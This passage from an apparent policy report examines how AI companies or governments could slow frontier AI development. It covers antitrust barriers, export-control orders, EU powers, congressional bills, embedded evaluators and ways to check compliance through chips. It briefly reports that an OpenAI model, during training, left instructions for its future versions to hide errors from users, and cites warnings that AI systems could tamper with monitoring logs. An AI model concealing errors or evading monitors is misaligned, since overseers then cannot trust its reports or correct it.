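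Another defence is to concede that an agreement exists and ask the court to apply the rule of reason. Courts sometimes apply it to restrictions on output when they have little experience with that type of arrangement, or when the product could not exist without it. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court reasoned that teams must agree on matters such as the size of the field, or they would have no contest to sell. Racing teams could defend a caution flag in the same way. AI companies can sell models without agreeing on anything, so they would have to rely mainly on the novelty of a safety pause. The NCAA lost even under the rule of reason, so persuading a court to apply it might not save the agreement.

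The companies would mainly want to argue that the pause protects people, but the precedent is against them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. A judge might be persuaded, but a company's lawyers have to advise it before any judge has ruled, and a successful private plaintiff can recover three times the actual damages.

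#### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development, largely through Amodei's essay and the public replies on 12 September, and that this reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

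The plaintiffs have a weak case on the public record. Posts praising an essay are little evidence of an agreement, particularly when one of them says the details still need work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also kept releasing new models and cutting prices, which makes it harder to show that subscribers lost anything. The lawsuit could still be expensive to defend and may discourage further talks. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case. That procedural ruling does not settle whether any agreement existed.

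The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects competitors who lobby the government together, so the companies can jointly call for a compulsory slowdown with much less legal risk than if they arranged one themselves.

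### Could the companies get permission?

In his September essay, Amodei suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. By 7 October, however, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

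These positions are easier to reconcile if discussing dangers is treated separately from agreeing on a pace of development. A 2014 policy statement by the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), says that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal review from October, describes the statement as a useful model for sharing incident reports and weaknesses in AI models. It adds that the statement does not necessarily cover release dates, investment in training or the pace of development.

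Officials have shown little enthusiasm for going further. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving a personal opinion. Two days later Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he offered to meet any frontier laboratory and said none had asked for a meeting. Woodward's Democratic predecessor, Jonathan Kanter, also thinks genuine safety work needs no exemption.

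Felstead (2026) sets out several ways to give the companies more certainty in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and limits damages to the actual loss. The act currently excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would allow them if the companies could show a link to reducing risk, through a transparent, time-limited process that was open to review. Congress could also copy the antitrust exemption in a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, though such an exemption would not cover an agreement to pause.

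The agencies could act without Congress. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, over Ferguson's dissent, and they have since opened a public inquiry into the subject. New guidelines could explain when a court should judge a safety pause under the rule of reason.

Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter", in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. The department relaunched these letters on 8 July 2026. Four weeks later it withdrew one it had issued in 1987, as Lent and Schwartz describe in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (2026). Even a letter that stays in force binds only the department. States and private plaintiffs can still sue, though a judge may find the department's view persuasive.

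Most experts nevertheless seem to prefer guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a panel of antitrust specialists for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) and published a selection of unnamed replies on 17 November. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One said industries had long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another said antitrust agencies should not weigh safety against competition, because doing so is outside their expertise and could invite other political goals. The Chamber did not say how many specialists replied, so its summary gives only a rough idea of opinion.

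As of early December, neither agency appears to have published guidance on a joint slowdown. A Justice Department memo of 3 December covers companies' own use of AI and their duties under existing law. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department also made clear it will not act as a "general regulator" of AI development.

### A standards body

A standards body, such as the one Hassabis proposed in July to test frontier models, could also call for a slowdown. It could learn about dangers at several companies at once if they let it examine their models before release. Its independence would depend on who paid for it and who chose its leaders.

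A mutual auditor would also have a somewhat better legal position than a pact between rivals. Felstead notes that, under a 2004 law, courts apply the rule of reason to standards organisations' work in developing standards, and he suggests that a mutual auditor might qualify as such an organisation. One of the Chamber's specialists also thought that a standards organisation could address safety within existing law. But the 2004 law does not protect the companies that take part in the organisation, so developers could still face claims if they used a technical standard to agree on release dates.

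The body's power over a developer would depend on what the developer lost by ignoring it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of New York's clearing house, which supervised its member banks before the Federal Reserve existed. It inspected members when rumours of trouble arose, and could suspend or expel any that did not pass. Expulsion hurt because banks needed the clearing house to settle payments with one another. An AI company needs nothing comparable from its rivals. American stockbrokers obey an industry-run body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, largely because federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to join it. A standards body for AI would need a similar law, or customers who refused to buy untested models, before it could slow a developer that did not want to join.

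## Which governments could order a slowdown

A government could pass the law that a standards body would need, or it could order a slowdown itself using any of three separate powers. It could stop a release, stop training or internal use, or, even when no single model has proved dangerous, set a pace for every developer, for example through a waiting period.

In early December 2026, governments could block some releases but had little control over training or internal use and no power to set the pace of development.

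| Government | Stop a release | Stop training or internal use | Set a pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | In part, through export controls on foreign users | Only by barring foreign staff from a model | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | No | No |
| European Union | Yes, within the EU | Mostly no | No |
| United Kingdom | No | No | No |

### The 18 days without Claude Fable 5

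The US government came closest to ordering a halt on 12 June, when Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Lutnick demanded an end to all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

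Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

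The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* concludes that Lutnick most likely relied on a 2018 export-control law. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company, in a private letter, that it needs a licence for any activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly sends such letters about chip sales to China, but it had never issued one this broad. Export law also treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export, so the order could apply to foreign engineers in San Francisco.

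Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, once Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reports. That standard is much vaguer than the capability thresholds in the companies' own policies, and other developers could not have used it to tell whether their models would pass.

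The suspension forced Anthropic to stop selling two models until an official allowed it to resume. The order applied only to Anthropic, so OpenAI and Google went on selling their models. Anthropic could also still train new models, and American employees could keep using the suspended ones.

Excluding foreign staff restricted internal use and could have slowed Anthropic's research if it had lasted, since American AI companies employ many researchers from abroad. But a company that checked its users' nationality could keep serving Americans under a similar order. Using export law to slow the whole industry would be harder still, because the government would have to treat each developer's ordinary domestic research as an export problem.

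The power is still strong against a single company. The order took effect within hours, and Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 law from ordinary court review. Just Security notes that some observers suspected the government of singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. The government published no reasons for the order, so Anthropic's rivals and the public could not tell whether it was a response to danger or part of a quarrel with the company.

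### Testing before release, if the developer agrees

On 2 June, ten days before the Fable letter, President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models. It told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer can therefore decline the test, or release a model that does badly on it.

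An earlier draft proposed 90 days. PPC Land (2026), citing the consultant Craig McDonogh, reports that Trump put off signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune (2026). He has continued to speak against slowing AI development.

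In August, the agencies finished the framework, which was the vetting plan that Siegler counted among the structures in preparation. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House went through it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. A classified threshold determines which models the framework covers.

*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes a lawsuit over the secrecy. There are good reasons to keep some details of weapons tests classified, but if the threshold is secret too, outsiders can't tell whether a company skipped a test or never needed one.

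The US government's testing body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISSI can test models that developers choose to hand over, but it cannot demand a model or block one.

CAISI is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Anthropic spent $10 million on compute roughly every four and a half hours in the third quarter. The centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. This arrangement could bring the centre more money and attention but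 also make its findings easier to suppress.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

- Technical controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
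- An internal team checks that these controls work and deals with any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord covers more of a company's work than the testing framework does, because it applies to training as well as release. But it sets no level of danger at which training must stop and no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model, most of the danger remains when there are audits but no speed limit.

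The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The government appoints no common auditor and there is no single method of testing, so one company could choose a much more lenient auditor than another and still comply. The signatories did accept that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

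Since October, the administration has set up new bodies and some deadlines. Trump's Super Intelligence Force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline, which expires in mid-February 2027. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) reports that the force told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

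The Justice Department announced a task force of its own on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate the department's AI investigations and lawsuits and advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It could help punish a company that broke existing law, which is different from telling a law-abiding company to slow down.

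On 3 December, officials met the six signatories and agreed on dates. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make the accord easier to check, since outsiders can ask each company in January who its auditor is, but a company that misses them faces embarrassment at most.

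### What American states can punish

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes all three as transparency laws. He says this approach makes developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. Anthropic supported all three laws, but Amodei now considers transparency insufficient.

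California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They must also send that office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models in-house, but no official can order a company to stop using them that way.

SB 53 also requires each large developer to follow the framework it publishes. If OpenAI promised to halt development at its Critical level and then carried on, California's attorney general could sue. This gives the companies' promises some legal force, but a company may still rewrite its framework if it publishes and explains the change. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate of sales.

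New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows a similar approach. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban. The ban would have given New York a legal ground for stopping a release, which none of the three states now has.

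A state can sometimes get more from a company by bargaining. When OpenAI needed Delaware's consent to restructure, the state obtained commitments about OpenAI's safety committee. But that agreement covers only OpenAI, and the committee, not the state, decides whether to halt a release.

### The European Union and Britain

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to stop a release. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the sections of the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models, which include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, restrict the model's sale in the EU, or withdraw the model from the EU market.

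A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. The maximum therefore rises quickly for a fast-growing company. Anthropic could be fined up to about $138 million this year, based on its 2025 revenue. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would raise next year's maximum to about $1 billion.

This power mostly does not cover training. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Its preamble also excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, if they are not essential to a product it sells and do not affect people's rights. A company could therefore train a model in the United States, use it only to build the next one and stay largely outside the Commission's authority.

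There are two partial exceptions. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ training calculations, so the Commission may hear about a training run that it cannot stop. Once a model is on sale in the EU, the developer must also reduce serious risks arising from the model's development. The Commission might use that duty to demand changes in how the company trains later versions, but the law may not allow it.

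The Commission also relies on companies to tell it when something has gone wrong. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the reporting duty depends on one uncertain definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this. It suggests reading the duty more broadly and giving companies stronger reasons to report voluntarily.

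Even after withdrawing from the EU market, a developer could carry on elsewhere without its European customers, and it might decide to launch in Europe last. The Commission could still have some influence on the pace of releases, because a global company would rather design one acceptable model than give up a market that large.

Britain has less legal power, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, and no British statute lets ministers block a frontier model or stop its training. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed an international compact on AI. It would do little to slow the leading companies unless the United States joined, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all subject mainly to American law. The United States and China have so far agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, which gives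 neither country authority over the other's developers.

### Bills before Congress

Three bills show how far members of Congress are willing to go.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would stop | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler | Release of a model that has not passed a security review | In House committees since November |
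| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Superintelligence, permanently, and other advanced development until federal rules exist | Before Congress since September |
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte | No halt in the reported changes, which add reporting and audits | Trahan is rewriting it |

Under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but MeriTalk reports that the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

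The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised the same weakness in another proposal, which would have required CAISSI's predecessor to test each model before release. It warned that such a requirement is effective only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up. The NSA has far more of both than CAISSI, but the workload could still be heavy. Over ten days in November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released seven models. If the bill had covered them all, the NSA would have had to review all seven at nearly the same time or let some through by default.

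A release review would not cover internal use either, so a company could spend a 60-day review using the new model to work on its successor.

Sanders and Casar go much further. Common Dreams (2026) reports that their bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. The bill is the only one of the three that would stop training throughout the industry. Its pause would have a defined end, but Congress or an agency could postpone it indefinitely by failing to write the regulations.

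The bill would also need a careful definition of superintelligence. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. If the government used the term for all AI, a court could not rely on the official meaning to distinguish a banned system from an ordinary chatbot.

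Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes.

#### The next Congress

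None of these bills had become law by early December, and any not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, where they may have a better chance. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November's elections. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. In the current House, more than two dozen members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

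Democrats can't pass a compulsory slowdown alone, because they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House to override him. A compulsory slowdown therefore requires either his consent or many Republicans voting against him. Trump has already reversed himself once on testing, by signing the June order, so he might consent to some form of mandatory review. A limit on the pace of development would conflict much more directly with what he has said.

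### Amodei's case for a power to block

In his June essay, Amodei argued that the government should regulate frontier AI as it regulates aircraft. Every model above a compute threshold would be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and to protect companies from political favouritism.

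According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Amodei's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington at the time. Five months later, Gottheimer and Lawler had introduced a bill containing one of them. By then, Amodei had gone further with a November proposal that would give the government all three powers. It would extend the blocking power to training and internal use, according to Diario TI, and add limits on pace.

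Aircraft regulation is a good precedent for stopping a release, because an inspector can examine a finished design before it carries passengers. It fits training less well, because a half-trained model's eventual abilities are hard to predict and a regulator would sometimes have to stop work based on a forecast. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted in Common Dreams, think case-by-case approval will fail because nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. This supports a general limit on pace, which does not depend on judging each model correctly.

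Amodei also wants any federal law to set minimum requirements, with states "free to go further in most areas", as quoted by Mowshowitz. Companies would still be liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they obeyed the federal rules. Mowshowitz agrees on frontier safety but would let Congress override state laws on more ordinary matters such as deepfakes and content labels.

Companies could face fifty sets of rules under a federal floor, which is the usual argument against one, but differences between state rules would matter less for a slowdown than they do for most products. A frontier developer trains one main model for the whole country, so it would probably build that model to satisfy the strictest large state. A single state could then slow national development if it had the power to stop training within its borders. But a company could move the training run to another state, so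 even a good state law would be a weak substitute for a federal one.

### Who would gain from the rules

Many opponents believe that companies such as Anthropic want regulation because it would protect them from competitors. Economists use the term regulatory capture for an industry shaping its regulation to serve itself. Sacks's version of the objection is about fixed costs. A safety team, an audit and a legal department cost roughly the same however much a company sells, so a large company can afford them more easily.

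If complying with a new law cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on compliance at its third-quarter rate of sales. A company with annual revenue of $500 million would spend 4%, and a start-up with $10 million would have to spend twice its revenue.

In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller also argues that a ten-person start-up could not afford testing and compliance. He adds that restrictions on open-source models would push smaller firms out of the market and leave customers dependent on companies such as Anthropic.

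Amodei replies that the rules would cover only frontier companies. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's June framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and also meet a size test, such as earning over $500 million from AI. This answers the objection about the ten-person start-up, which would be exempt. The exemption does not fully answer Sacks, because a company just above the threshold would still carry a far heavier burden relative to its revenue than the leaders. A fee that rose with revenue and paid for the testing would reduce the difference.

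The reply is also weaker for developers of open-weight models. Amodei doesn't single them out in his June proposals on regulation, but he wants the government to be able to reverse a release, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A cautious regulator might therefore demand much stronger evidence before an open release. That demand would have a real safety justification, and it would also help companies that sell access to closed models.

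Limiting the rules to a few companies could make another kind of capture more likely, because a regulator that oversees about five developers would depend on them for information and probably recruit from them. Westover and Sheffield fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The suspension of Fable 5 points to the opposite danger, that officials could use their blocking power against a company they dislike. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help with both dangers, because outsiders could then see when the regulator had been too lenient or too harsh.

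The best evidence for the capture theory is Anthropic's private lobbying. In October its lobbyists promoted an industry draft bill that would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, says this is the only federal bill the company has backed and that it contained none of the sensible measures in Amodei's essay. He predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws.

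Amodei has since promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities as chief executive. To find out whether he means it, Bullock suggests that someone write the strong federal bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

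## How compliance would be checked and how a slowdown would end

A law that limited training, internal use or the pace of development would need inspectors who could tell whether companies were obeying it. Some limits are much easier to check than others.

| Limit | What an inspector must find out | What outsiders can see | An easy way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld release | Whether customers can use the model | Nearly everything | Offer it under another name or to selected partners |
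| Halted training run | Whether the run's chips are idle or doing other work | Nothing directly | Move the run to another data centre |
| Cap on research compute | How the company divides its compute among research, safety and customers | Total spending, months later | Record capability research as safety work |
| Waiting period | Who is using the new model, and for what | Nothing | Use a partly trained copy |

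A company can't sell a model without telling customers about it, so rivals and researchers can test a new release within hours. Using a model internally leaves no public trace. Outsiders learned that OpenAI had suspended its long-horizon model only because OpenAI told them. METR has argued since January 2025 that testing before release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. Secrecy also makes companies less willing to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, mutual pacing can collapse if a company can hide its progress for long enough.

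A developer's own records could show much of what outsiders miss. The software that controls access to a model can log who used it, when and for which project. An inspector could check Anthropic's 14-day wait by searching those logs for capability researchers using the new model. Amodei also wants a law to require a risk assessment before training or internal deployment, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Inspectors could compare that assessment with the logs.

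The logs must also be safe from tampering by the models. In October, METR warned that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour and advised developers to protect monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. Inspectors would therefore need copies of the logs that neither the company's researchers nor its models could alter.

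### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators could read these records and question the people who made them. Amodei wants the evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. He considers such evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had both made agreements with evaluators, but on very different terms.

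| Company | Evaluator | Assignment | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its findings, with narrow redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological risks in the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model testing and alignment | Terms unsettled in October |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Two reports, with redactions |
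| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Its findings, with redactions |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' inner workings during training | Some findings, though it reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic gave METR the broadest access. Six METR researchers have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

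METR could probably use this access to check Anthropic's pretraining delay by comparing the planned start date with records of the run. But it might not be able to publish the evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers information about compute and training commercially sensitive.

OpenAI's terms are narrower, although Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements it signed on 16 November cover specific questions for limited periods. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four evaluators could therefore do their jobs well and still miss a broken promise to slow down.

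OpenAI also controls whom Apollo can talk to. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, though they may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

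Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed call the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. The published terms support the researchers on this point, though former employees may have a grievance.

#### Independence, staff and trade secrets

Both companies choose their own evaluators, and some of those evaluators have other ties to the companies. Anthropic pays Accenture for Faculty's work, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for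 more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

METR has fewer financial ties. Its *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's social ties are too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

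METR has criticised Anthropic despite these ties. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence.

Gyges's other objections, that METR has too few people and no authority, are harder to answer. Anthropic has nearly 900 employees for each of METR's six evaluators. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects a team that small to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but METR cannot give orders, and Rosenbacke and colleagues objected to the same comparison partly for that reason. Anthropic was not obliged to act on METR's criticism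 in May.

The companies also worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion in October included having employees watch evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The concern is reasonable, since attackers stole a key to public AI models from METR earlier this year, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a joint slowdown would require someone to compare the companies, and METR is well placed to do so because it works at both. Staff might also speak less freely to evaluators with a colleague watching.

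Technology can reduce the conflict over secrets for some tests. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a method for testing Google's models that hides the evaluator's questions from Google. That works for a fixed set of questions, but an inspector checking a slowdown would still need to look through internal records. MINT Research also describes four levels of assurance for AI audits, which the auditing institute AVERI defined in January 2026. They range from audits of limited length to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. A binding slowdown would need checks near the top of that scale, but OpenAI's short pilots are near the bottom.

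### Checking the chips

Chips are harder to hide than files. A frontier training run uses many thousands of them for weeks, often in a data centre that belongs to another company. The owner's billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so an inspector can estimate the most training the customer could have done:

calculations = chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds.

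Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip has a maximum speed of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and runs at 40% of it. Together they perform about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, twice the level at which a developer must notify the European Commission. Records of this chip use alone would not show whether the developer had trained a model or served customers.

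Measurements of network traffic and power could help distinguish training a model from serving it to customers. In pretraining, thousands of chips exchange data in step for weeks. Chips that serve customers work in smaller groups, and their workload rises and falls with demand. Reinforcement learning is harder to identify because the model spends much of the time generating attempts at tasks, which looks much like answering customers. Capability and safety research can look identical on the chips, since both may involve training the same model in the same way. To enforce a cap on capability research, inspectors would also have to read project plans and interview staff.

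| Check | What it can show | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre and cloud records | How many chips a developer used, and for how long | In everyday use for billing |
| Network and power measurements | Whether chips are probably pretraining a model or serving customers | Data already available, but little tested against deliberate disguise |
| Security features in chips | Whether a chip runs approved software, or roughly where it is | Partly on the market |
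| Proof of training | Whether a model came from the declared training run | Research stage |

Cloud and data-centre records could help inspectors soonest. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report large training runs and computing clusters, and METR suggested ways to strengthen the rule's security and testing requirements. The rule had not taken effect when President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on in January 2025. Under a new rule, the records would have to go to a regulator, because some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its rivals. Google would be reporting on its own data centres, so someone independent would have to check its records.

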